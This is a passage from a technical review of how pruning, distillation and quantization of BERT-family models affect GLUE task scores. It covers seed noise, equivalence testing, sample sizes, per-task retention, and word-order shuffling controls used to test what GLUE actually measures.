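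Part of the variation comes from failed runs, which end with a score no better than the majority-class baseline. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to vanishing gradients. Early in training, the gradients used to update the lower layers become so small that those layers hardly learn. Mosbach and colleagues also tested other researchers' explanation, that small datasets cause the failures, by training BERT-large on only 1,000 examples each from MRPC, CoLA and QNLI. With the usual three passes through the data, many runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed, on CoLA.

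To fix this, they restore a standard correction that keeps the first training steps small, and they make 20 passes through the data instead of 3. The table gives the mean development-set score over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Usual fine-tuning | Revised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

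BERT-large's average on RTE with the usual method was below the majority-class baseline of 53. A compressed model that scored 60 would have a raw retention of 118% relative to that average. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, so failed runs are mainly a concern when the original model is larger.

RTE scores remain quite noisy even with the revised method. If the original and compressed models' scores each have a standard deviation of 2.7 points and researchers run each model five times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.7 points from seeds alone.

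Seed noise also depends on the training settings. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On RTE, which is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the standard deviation was 0.5 points with their GLUE settings and 18.2 with their SuperGLUE settings. The SuperGLUE runs used twice the learning rate and a different data split. A compression study therefore can't safely reuse another paper's estimate of seed noise. The noise can be even greater on unfamiliar data such as HANS, which tests whether models rely on inference shortcuts.

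### Why "no significant drop" does not show retention

Comparisons on a small test set have low statistical power, so they rarely give a significant result. This makes it hard to show that a new model is better. It also means that a test can easily find "no significant drop" after compression even when the model has become worse.

Suppose that, of the 277 RTE questions, BERT-base correctly answers 30 that a compressed model gets wrong, and the compressed model correctly answers 22 that BERT-base gets wrong. The compressed model then scores 2.9 points lower, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.3, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 7.2, which would be almost half of BERT-base's lead over the majority-class baseline.

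Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reading a non-significant result as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misreadings of statistics in science. Such a result can mean that there is no important difference or that the study was too small to find one. To tell these cases apart, they recommend an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

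For compression, a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test is usually enough, since a compressed model that beats the original is no problem. The test only has to rule out a loss larger than the margin. In the RTE example, the model would fail with any margin below 7.2 points.

A loss can also be statistically significant but unimportant. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of QQP's 40,430 development examples, a quarter-point loss is significant, yet the same data would easily rule out a one-point loss.

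Someone still has to choose the margin, and researchers who compress language models have no standard rule for doing so. Drug regulators, by contrast, accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its level in the body to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original, and found no numerical margin set in advance for any of them.

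### How many examples a retention claim needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of test items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m².

Here d is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m is the margin. For a one-sided 5% level, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. With d = 12% and a margin of one point,

n = 2.487² × 0.12 / 0.01² ≈ 7,420.

The formula comes from scoring each item as 1 if only the original model is right, −1 if only the compressed model is right, and 0 otherwise. The measured loss is the average of these scores. If the models are equally accurate, the true average is zero and each score has variance d, so the standard error of the measured loss is √(d/n). To pass the test, the measured loss must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. For this to happen 80% of the time, that cutoff must be 0.842 standard errors above the true loss of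 zero. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

Singh's figure of 7,420 items is correct for a one-sided test, but Singh presents it as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test. A two-sided test can fail in either direction, so it needs more items for the same power. The formula in Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) uses 1.282 instead of 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 10,300.

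The required sample size depends heavily on the margin and on how much worse the compressed model truly is. Widening the margin to two points cuts the sample size for a one-sided test to 1,855. If the margin stays at one point but the compressed model is truly half a point worse, the required sample size rises to nearly 30,000.

The 12% figure is the median in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed language models, none on GLUE. Rates on GLUE will differ by task, but retraining changes some answers even without compression. Pairs of Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa runs gave different answers to about 7% of RTE questions. At that rate, it would take about 4,500 questions to show that a retrained copy was no more than one point worse than the original.

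If the rate is 12% on every task, only the MNLI and QQP development sets are large enough to rule out a one-point loss. The smallest loss that could be ruled out is 1.2 points on QNLI, 2.9 on SST-2, 4.3 on MRPC and 5.2 on RTE. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect their sample can rule out. On RTE, that would mean treating a 5.2-point loss as negligible, although it is about a third of BERT-base's lead over the majority-class baseline.

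Researchers could compare models more precisely using the official RTE test set, even though its labels are secret. When two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one must be right, so researchers can find d by comparing the two sets of answers. They can get the loss from the scores on the GLUE website. With 3,000 questions and a d of 12%, they could rule out a loss of 1.6 points.

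Such a test still compares only two particular fine-tuned networks. To claim that a compression method generally preserves accuracy, researchers also need to repeat the training with several seeds.

### The small-task dilemma

The tasks with little training data, which Wang and colleagues included to reward general knowledge of English, are also among the noisiest. They make the average less reliable, since an error of 5.6 points on RTE alone moves an eight-task average by 0.7 points. But dropping them usually makes compression look less harmful. DistilBERT's raw retention is 96% on the eight tasks other than WNLI, 97% without RTE, and 98% when CoLA is dropped as well. Many studies drop at least some of these tasks, including a pruning study by Gordon and colleagues that left out the smallest ones.

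Combining the tasks in one statistical test doesn't solve the problem. Kübler and colleagues propose a test that pools all the items into one dataset. With about 20,000 items, it detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a large language model. On GLUE's development sets, however, RTE would supply less than 0.5% of the items, so the test could miss a serious loss on that task. They also propose a test based on the task with the clearest drop, which would give RTE more influence but wouldn't make its 277 questions more informative. Reducing the sampling error takes more labelled questions, because better fine-tuning and more seeds can reduce only the noise from training.

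## Experiments that vary the amount of compression

Compressing the same model by several different amounts helps researchers distinguish real losses from noise. A one-point drop on a small task could be chance, but a steady decline as more weights are removed probably isn't. These experiments also show which tasks' scores fall first.

### Pruning BERT in steps of 10%

In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) deleted the weights closest to zero from the published BERT-base, making separate versions with 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the weights removed. They did this gradually over 10,000 steps of further pre-training on Wikipedia and books, then trained for another 90,000 steps to let the remaining weights adjust. They fine-tuned each version on five GLUE tasks, tried four learning rates, and kept the best development score. They left out WNLI because of its known problems,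 and RTE, MRPC and STS-B because results on such small datasets are noisy.

A second series of experiments set the same weights to zero but let them change again during fine-tuning. This control separates two kinds of damage. Setting a weight to zero erases the information it held from pre-training, and keeping it at zero also reduces the network's capacity to learn the task. If the score recovers when the weights can change, the drop came from lost capacity; otherwise, it came from lost information.

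The table gives accuracy on each task, including CoLA, for which Gordon and colleagues use accuracy instead of GLUE's usual Matthews correlation. The pre-training loss measures how badly a model does at BERT's original training exercise, so lower is better.

| Sparsity | Pre-training loss | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 83.1 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 87.2 |
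| 30% | 1.86 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| 40% | 1.93 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 86.7 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 81.8 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 85.6 |
| 60%, weights freed | 2.25 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 76.4 | 85.7 |
| 70% | 2.62 | 79.5 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 83.9 |
| 80% | 3.44 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| 80%, weights freed | 3.44 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
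| 90% | 5.83 | 64.8 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 90%, weights freed | 5.83 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 69.1 | 77.9 |

Up to 30–40% sparsity, the average GLUE score drops by at most half a point. CoLA's score drops by 0.7 points at 40%, which corresponds to only about seven sentences.

Scores start to fall between 40% and 60% pruning, and letting the pruned weights train again during fine-tuning hardly helps. At 60%, the average scores with the weights fixed or retrained differ by only 0.1 points (85.6 and 85.7). The retrained networks fit their training examples well, so they have enough capacity. Gordon and colleagues conclude that these networks lack information from pre-training, which the much smaller task datasets can't replace.

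At 70% pruning and above, lack of capacity adds to the damage. At 90%, freeing the weights raises the average by 4.5 points but leaves it more than 9 points below the original. The freed networks were trained for 13 to 15 passes through the data and the pruned ones for only 3, so some of the recovery may come from the longer training.

Other studies roughly agree on how much pruning is harmless. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights in one step, with no further pre-training, and then fine-tuned the models. They could remove about 30–50% of the weights without a significant loss in performance. *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) reports no noticeable drop on SST-2, QNLI, MRPC and RTE until about 30% of the weights are removed, even when BERT-base gets no training after pruning.

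The percentage of weights removed means little, however, unless we know how they were chosen. When Gordon and colleagues deleted 30% of the weights at random, the average fell to 83.3, slightly worse than when they deleted the smallest 70%.

### What the average misses

At 70% sparsity, the pruned model averages 83.9, which is 96% of the original's score and the same raw retention as DistilBERT's on eight tasks. Raw retention understates the loss on CoLA, where always answering "acceptable" gets 69.1%. The original model's 79.1% is only 10 points above that majority-class baseline, and the pruned model loses 6.4 of those points.

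The next table applies the above-chance formula to all five tasks, using the baselines listed by Prasanna and colleagues for the other four.

| Task | Raw retention at 70% sparsity | Above-chance retention at 70% | Raw retention at 90% | Above-chance retention at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 96% | 93% | 78% | 62% |
| QQP | 98% | 93% | 90% | 66% |
| QNLI | 97% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| SST-2 | 98% | 95% | 87% | 71% |
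| CoLA | 92% | 36% | 87% | 0% |
| Mean of the five percentages | 96% | 82% | 84% | 50% |

At 70%, four tasks keep 93% or more of their above-chance score, but CoLA keeps only about a third. An average score of 83.9 does not show this difference.

At 90% compression, the average score falls from 87.2 to 73.4. Raw retention is 84%, but above-chance retention is 50%, or 59% if the scores are averaged before taking the ratio. Raw retention is higher for CoLA (87%) than for MNLI (78%), although the model does no better on CoLA than a program that ignores the sentence. On GLUE's own metric for CoLA, the model would score 0. If the original model scored 56.3 on that metric, as BERT-base does in the DistilBERT paper, raw retention for the five tasks would be about 72%.

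The training losses confirm that the network failed to learn CoLA at 90%. Its loss is 0.61, while a network that gave every sentence a 69% probability of being "acceptable" would have a loss of about 0.62 on data with that mix of labels. The freed network also plateaus at 0.61, even after 15 passes through the data. The control therefore fails for CoLA at 90%, because it was supposed to compare networks that had all learned the training data.

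At 70%, the control does work for CoLA. The freed network fits the training sentences about as well as the ordinary original does (a loss of 0.28 against 0.26), but it does worse on new sentences, with a development score of 74.4 against 80.6 for an original given the longer training. Capacity therefore can't explain much of that gap.

### Why CoLA loses more than QQP

Gordon and colleagues write that pruning another 30% of BERT's weights lowers accuracy by roughly one point on QQP and ten on CoLA. In their main series, going from 40% to 70% sparsity lowers the scores by 1.5 points on QQP and 5.7 on CoLA. The closest match to the rough figures, with drops of 1.1 and 9.3 points, comes from a third series, in which they pruned after fine-tuning.

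They also found that scores in the freed series fall roughly linearly as pre-training loss rises. Between 0% and 80% sparsity, scores drop by about 6.5 points on CoLA, 2.7 on MNLI, 2.5 on QNLI, 2.0 on SST-2 and 0.8 on QQP for each extra unit of pre-training loss.

There are two obvious explanations. Judging grammar may need more of what BERT learned in pre-training than spotting duplicate questions does. Or QQP may have enough labelled data, more than 40 times as much as CoLA, for the model to relearn what pruning erased. Gordon and colleagues say they can't tell which is right. Their control distinguishes the effect of lost information from that of lost capacity, but the tasks also differ in how much labelled data they have, so the experiment can't show whether a task's needs or the size of its dataset explains the result.

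Their results weakly support both. At 90% sparsity, letting the pruned weights change recovers 6.4 of the 9.4 points lost on QQP and 8.1 of the 18.3 lost on MNLI, the two largest datasets. It recovers about a quarter of the loss on QNLI and SST-2, and nothing on CoLA. This pattern fits the relearning explanation, but Gordon and colleagues interpret it differently. They think fitting a large dataset requires a large network, so fixing weights at zero lowers scores on large datasets at lower sparsity than on small ones.

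On the other hand, SST-2 has about a sixth of MNLI's data but loses 4.0 points at 80% sparsity where MNLI loses 7.2. Data can't be the whole story. (The gap between MNLI and QQP, by contrast, is mostly a matter of scale. At 80% QQP loses only 3.6 points, but above-chance retention is 85% on MNLI and 87% on QQP.)

The data explanation can be tested by holding the task fixed and varying the number of training examples, as Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) did in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* with RoBERTa-base on GLUE tasks. They fine-tuned the original and pruned models on random samples of a task's training data, from a small share to all of it. Pruning lowered scores more when there was less data. They measured this loss relative to the original model's score, which would tend to hide the effect, because with little data the original is closer to chance and its score has less room to fall. So the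 amount of training data does matter within a single task, but this doesn't rule out that CoLA also needs more from pre-training. A direct test would be to cut QQP and MNLI down to CoLA's 8,551 examples and compare the three tasks.

The title refers to DNA that biologists once thought useless. Yin and colleagues argue that small weights also only seem useless, because they hold knowledge that hard tasks need, even though easy tasks don't. To check that the values of these weights matter, and not just the freedom to adjust them, they compared several ways of fine-tuning. When they set the small weights to zero and then let fine-tuning change them, the score didn't recover. When they kept the small weights but froze them, the score barely fell. They could freeze 90% of the weights on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI without loss, and 70% on CoLA. This agrees with Gordon and colleagues' control. Yin and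 colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they tried to reverse it only by fine-tuning on the task, not by more pre-training.

To compare tasks, the paper defines difficulty as the human score minus the model's, divided by the human score. With RoBERTa-large, that gives 9.9% for RTE, 2.3% for CoLA, 1.6% for SST-2, 0.5% for STS-B, −3.5% for QNLI and −14.2% for QQP. QQP is the easiest by this measure, which is consistent with its small losses. But the human scores come from Nangia and Bowman's briefly instructed crowdworkers, who got 80.4% on QQP. They may have disagreed with Quora about what counts as a duplicate, which would make the task look easy for the model regardless of how much knowledge it takes.

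### Subnetworks that transfer between tasks

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of BERT-base that can still learn each task as well as the whole model. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, deleted the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their pre-trained values, and repeated. This produces a mask, which lists the weights to keep. They then fine-tuned the masked network and compared it with full BERT.

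The table shows the highest sparsity at which no loss was found, first ignoring drops of up to one standard deviation and then counting any drop as a loss. The last two columns show the change in score at 50% sparsity with two general-purpose masks. One mask removes the smallest pre-trained weights. The other comes from repeatedly pruning and retraining BERT on its pre-training task of guessing hidden words.

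| Task | Training examples | No loss, with margin | No loss, no margin | Smallest weights deleted | Hidden-word mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 60% | 50% | −7.2 | −0.8 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 50% | 40% | −8.8 | −1.1 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 50% | 40% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 50% | 40% | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 60% | 50% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 70% | 50% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
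| QQP | 363,846 | 90% | 70% | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 70% | 70% | +0.9 | +1.0 |

Chen and colleagues report "no discernible relationship" between these sparsities and properties such as training-set size. That conclusion depends heavily on WNLI, which has the least training data and a no-loss sparsity of 90%. But full BERT scores 54.9 on WNLI, below the majority-class baseline, so it had no measured skill on the task for pruning to remove. Over the nine GLUE tasks, the rank correlation between training-set size and no-loss sparsity (with the margin) is 0.27, but it rises to 0.74 when WNLI is excluded. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset outside GLUE, does go against this trend. It has about 89,000 examples, yet its no-loss sparsity is only 40%, lower than on any GLUE task.

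The last two columns show the pattern more clearly because they compare all tasks at the same sparsity. Scores fall on all four tasks with under 10,000 examples and rise slightly on the four larger ones. The gains are probably due to noise or a slightly weak baseline, as full BERT's 82.4 on MNLI is lower than most papers report.

Noise also affects the no-loss columns. The standard deviation between runs is 3.6 points on RTE but 0.1 on MRPC, so a subnetwork can do considerably worse on RTE and still count as having no loss. This may be why RTE, which has less data, seems to tolerate more pruning than MRPC.

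The choice of which weights to delete matters most on the small tasks. At 50% sparsity, the MRPC score falls 8.8 points with the simplest mask but only 0.2 with a mask found on MRPC itself. Gordon and colleagues, however, found no benefit from fine-tuning before pruning. It changed fewer than 6% of the choices, and the scores were the same or worse. They pruned to each level after a single round of fine-tuning, while Chen and colleagues repeated the cycle of fine-tuning and pruning many times.

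The two studies differ most on QQP at 90% sparsity. Gordon and colleagues report 81.1, or 87.5 when the pruned weights are allowed to change again, while Chen and colleagues report 90.0, almost the same as full BERT. When repeated pruning uses QQP's 364,000 labelled pairs, a tenth of the network seems to be enough for this task.

Masks made for one task usually transfer badly to others. At 70% sparsity, MRPC's mask matches the task's own mask on only one other task, and MNLI's mask does so on four. The hidden-word mask does so on all of them, so Chen and colleagues call it universal and suggest that it could replace full BERT. But "universal" means only that it matches each task's own mask at the same sparsity, and at 70% some of those masks score well below full BERT. On CoLA, the hidden-word mask scores 46.7, better than the 39.4 from CoLA's own mask but well below full BERT's 54.5. On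 SST-2, which uses film reviews, it scores 91.9 against full BERT's 92.1, so testing on that task alone would not reveal the loss.

### Combining pruning, distillation and quantization

Companies often use several compression methods at once. In *Combining Compressions for Multiplicative Size Scaling on Natural Language Tasks*, Movva, Lei and colleagues (2022) tested every combination of three methods on six sizes of BERT, in more than 34,000 fine-tuning runs. The methods were storing weights in 8 bits, distilling from a fine-tuned BERT-large, and pruning 40% or 60% of the weights outside the vocabulary table. For each task, they looked for the smallest model that scored within half a point of the uncompressed one. The table shows how many times smaller that model was, averaged over tasks.

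| Methods | Starting from BERT-large | Starting from BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Distillation | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Pruning | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Quantization and distillation | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Quantization and pruning | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Distillation and pruning | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| All three | 18.1 | 11.1 |

If two methods did independent damage, their compression ratios would roughly multiply. Quantization and pruning do worse than that. For BERT-base, they achieve 3.1 together, compared with a product of 4.4 (2.6 × 1.7). Quantization and distillation do better, with 5.9 instead of 4.7. Distillation seems to make up for accuracy that the other methods lose. It was also used with extra data, 10 to 30 altered copies of each training example, which the other methods were not. Movva and colleagues tried the copies without distillation on MRPC and QNLI and saw no benefit, so the extra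 data alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The 11.1 averages ratios from different tasks and, often, different models, so it doesn't mean that one model an eleventh of the size of BERT-base stays within half a point on every task. Half a point on RTE is only one or two questions, and each score is the best of 60 runs. Most importantly, the eight tasks count MNLI twice and leave out CoLA, the task where performance fell most in Gordon and colleagues' sweep, so the study doesn't show whether a model compressed elevenfold can still judge grammar.

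Pruning clearly hurt SST-2, STS-B and MRPC even where the average score held up. Between 60% and 80% sparsity, scores often dropped steeply, especially on STS-B, MRPC and RTE, the three smallest datasets in the study. Movva and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues as evidence that scores fall more on tasks with small datasets, but Chen and colleagues saw no such relationship.

### Later results

In *Quantization-Aware and Tensor-Compressed Training of Transformers for Natural Language Understanding*, Yang, Choudhary and colleagues (2023) replaced BERT-base's large tables of weights with products of much smaller ones, then stored those in as few as 4 bits per number. At 88 times smaller, the model loses 6.0 points on MNLI, 4.5 on SST-2, 4.3 on QNLI and 2.9 on MRPC, by far the smallest of the four datasets. These losses seem to contradict the idea that tasks with small datasets lose first, but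 BERT-base scored only 68 on MRPC, so it had less to lose there. The compressed model keeps 85% of BERT-base's above-chance score on MRPC, 88% on MNLI and 89% on the other two, so by this measure MRPC loses the most. The MRPC model also made 20 passes through its data at each stage of training, against 3 for MNLI.

Two studies from 2026 removed whole parts of a network instead of single weights. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, cut 40% of the removable units from BERT-base, about a quarter of all its parameters, and retrained it briefly. CoLA fell from 55.9 to 39.6, a loss of 29%. MNLI lost 2.8 points, QQP 2.3 and SST-2 1.5, while QNLI and MRPC rose by less than a point. But the original models were poorly trained. Their MNLI score was 63.7, some 20 points below normal, so the small changes on tasks other than CoLA mean little.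 The CoLA result is more convincing because its starting score was normal and the drop is large.

*Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) covers several methods for removing attention heads, the units through which words in a text influence one another, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. When a quarter of the heads are removed, the model still scores at least 92.8 on SST-2 with every method. When half are removed, every method gets 47.3% on RTE, or 131 of the 277 questions, which is exactly what a model would get by always giving the less common answer. Most methods also collapse on MRPC. The paper singles out one method for its resilience because it keeps an F1 of 81.4 there, but always answering "equivalent" gives about 81. The model pruned with that method still scores 89.6 on SST-2, so it has kept much of its ability on that task but may have lost all of it on RTE and MRPC.

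RTE scores don't always fall steadily as compression increases. In *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), the RTE score of OLMoE, a generative model, rises from 71.5 to 75.5 at 25% sparsity, then falls to 57.0 at 50%. The rise amounts to 11 questions, which could easily be chance. The score at 50% sparsity is only about 4 points above the majority-class baseline.

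### Which tasks lose first

The evidence for early loss is strongest for CoLA, where scores drop sharply in every one of these pruning studies that tests it at high sparsity. Distillation results are consistent with this, since CoLA is the weakest task for TinyBERT and MiniLM, and the second weakest for DistilBERT after RTE. QQP is usually among the last tasks to lose performance. The order of the tasks in between depends on the method, the metric and how much training follows compression.

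| Task | When it loses | Main evidence | Where studies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | early | 36% above-chance retention at 70% sparsity (Gordon and colleagues) | little disagreement, but Movva and colleagues and Yang and colleagues leave it out |
| MRPC | early | 8.8 points lost at 50% with the simplest mask (Chen and colleagues) | smallest raw loss in Yang and colleagues; slight gain in Wang |
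| RTE | early, but very noisy | 7.2 points lost at 50% with the simplest mask (Chen and colleagues) | Jaiswal and colleagues see no sharp drop in BERT-base until about 60% |
| STS-B | fairly early | no-loss limit of 40–50% (Chen and colleagues); steep drop after 60% (Movva and colleagues) | few studies test it |
| SST-2 | disputed | 71% above-chance retention at 90%, the highest of five tasks (Gordon and colleagues) | among the tasks that pruning hurts most in Movva and colleagues |
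| QNLI | fairly late | no-loss limit of 50–70% (Chen and colleagues) | steepest above-chance fall after CoLA at 90% in Gordon and colleagues |
| MNLI | fairly late | no-loss limit of 70% (Chen and colleagues) | largest raw loss in Yang and colleagues |
| QQP | late | no-loss limit of 70–90% (Chen and colleagues) | loses more than SST-2 in Wang |
| WNLI | can't be ranked | original model below the majority-class baseline | none |

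## Control experiments on what GLUE requires

The pruning experiments show when GLUE scores fall, but a score that doesn't fall is evidence of understanding only if the tasks require understanding. Researchers can check whether they do by using a control, which is a model or input with something deliberately removed. If a model known to lack an ability still scores well, a good score can't show that a compressed model has kept that ability.

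In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

P(good score | ability kept) / P(good score | ability lost).

If the ratio is close to 1, the score is not evidence either way. Most control experiments on GLUE have tested word order, because it is easy to remove and English depends on it to show who did what to whom.

### Shuffling the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on seven GLUE tasks in the usual way. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each development example. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" In tasks with two texts, they left the other text unchanged.

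For the six yes-or-no tasks, they kept only examples that the model had originally answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing gives 50%. If p is the accuracy after shuffling, their sensitivity score is

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50).

A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no answers, and 1 means that it reduced the model's performance to chance. The table shows averages over the three models and ten random shuffles. The last column comes from a second test that swapped only two nouns.

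| Task | Correct answers that survive shuffling | Sensitivity | Correct answers that survive a noun swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

On every task except CoLA, the models kept between 75% and 90% of their correct answers. This is slightly less damning than it looks, because a careful reader would probably answer "not a duplicate" when one of the questions is gibberish, and that was already the right answer for half of the examples. Such a reader would keep 50% of the correct answers, but the models kept far more. On QNLI, even if they kept every correct "no", they must still have kept 79% of their correct "yes" answers.

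To find out what the models relied on, Pham and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides words at random to estimate how much each contributes to the answer. They took 523 SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, and looked up each sentence's most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The dictionary listed 300 of these words, and in 293 cases the word alone gave the right label. These were the sentences least affected by shuffling, so the share would be lower for SST-2 as a whole.

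On QNLI, RoBERTa seems to rely on words that the question and passage share. Pham and colleagues found 15 of its 144 attention heads that link matching words, such as "manage" and "managed". Switching those heads off lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. The model also labeled a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo program as answering "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

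Pham and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to spot sentences with two words swapped. On QNLI, its sensitivity rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but its average score rose only from 92.6 to 92.7. On SST-2, sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 0.46 and the score fell by 0.3 points. The largest gain in score was one point on RTE, or about three questions. They present the gains as a benefit of attending to word order. The more important result for compression is that the models' sensitivity to word order changed a lot while their scores hardly moved.

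### Objections to the shuffling test

Shuffled text is unlike anything in the models' training data, so their behaviour on it may be a poor guide to how they handle normal sentences. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) raises this objection and measures the value of word order differently, by estimating the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who already has the sentences. The more the sentences help to predict the labels, the shorter the code. On MNLI, sentences with shuffled words cut the code to 75% of the length needed without any sentences, and normal sentences cut it to 50%, so word order accounts for about half of the saving. Word order shortened the code on all the GLUE tasks tested, and on CoLA the words did not help without it.

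A model that copes with shuffled words might be working out what the original sentence meant. People can do this with "Is chasing two balls the cat", because only the cat could be doing the chasing. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained Google's T5 to put shuffled words back in order. It succeeded on 95% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but on only 51% of those like "Sam beats John", where both orders make sense. They then estimated how easily the original order of each GLUE sentence could be recovered. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer after shuffling when the order was easy to recover, although the uncertainty interval for this effect just includes zero. On RTE, its answers became nearly random for the sentences that were hardest to restore, but on SST-2 they hardly changed.

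*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports a similar result. Shuffling the words lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent once a language model had rearranged them into their most likely order.

These are good reasons not to conclude that BERT ignores grammar, but they don't make the GLUE score a valid test of grammar. A model can get an item right by matching keywords or by reassembling the sentence, and it earns the same score either way.

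### Pre-training on shuffled text

Pham and colleagues' models were all trained on normal English and given shuffled words only in the test. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pre-trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned it on normal GLUE sentences.

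Three other controls were more severe. One model was pre-trained on normal text but without position signals, which mark each word's place in the text. Another was pre-trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it couldn't learn which words occur together. The third had no pre-training.

The averages below cover SST-2, MRPC, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. They and the retention figures are calculated from Sinha and colleagues' development scores and the majority-class baselines used earlier.

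| Pre-training | CoLA | Average of six other tasks | Raw retention | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 52.5 | 87.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled sentences | 31.1 | 84.6 | 96.5% | 91% |
| Normal text, no position signals | 2.4 | 73.2 | 83.5% | 58% |
| Random words | 0.9 | 72.0 | 82.1% | 54% |
| None | 8.1 | 69.1 | 78.8% | 46% |

On the same six tasks, DistilBERT also keeps 96.5% of BERT's raw score and 91% of its above-chance score. A model pre-trained only on scrambled sentences therefore keeps as much of the normal model's score as DistilBERT keeps of BERT's. The two may differ on CoLA, where DistilBERT loses only 5 points and the shuffled model loses 21. But Sinha and colleagues' CoLA scores vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for the normal model.

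Direct tests of grammar show a much larger loss. Sinha and colleagues hid the verb in each sentence and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one, such as "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". On one set with equal numbers of singular and plural verbs, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%. Guessing gives 50%, so the shuffled model kept about 22% of the normal model's margin over chance.

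They ran this test before fine-tuning, and the model probably learned some grammar later from the GLUE training sentences. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well, scores on normal development sentences dropped noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI. A compressed model could also relearn grammar during fine-tuning, and its GLUE score alone wouldn't show that it had.

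### The reply to the shuffled models

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled model had learned something about word order. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

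Ravishankar and colleagues tested for word-order information in the models' internal vectors by training a simple classifier on them to decide which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right about 81% of the time with the normal model, 65–72% with the shuffled one and 50–53% with the one without position signals.

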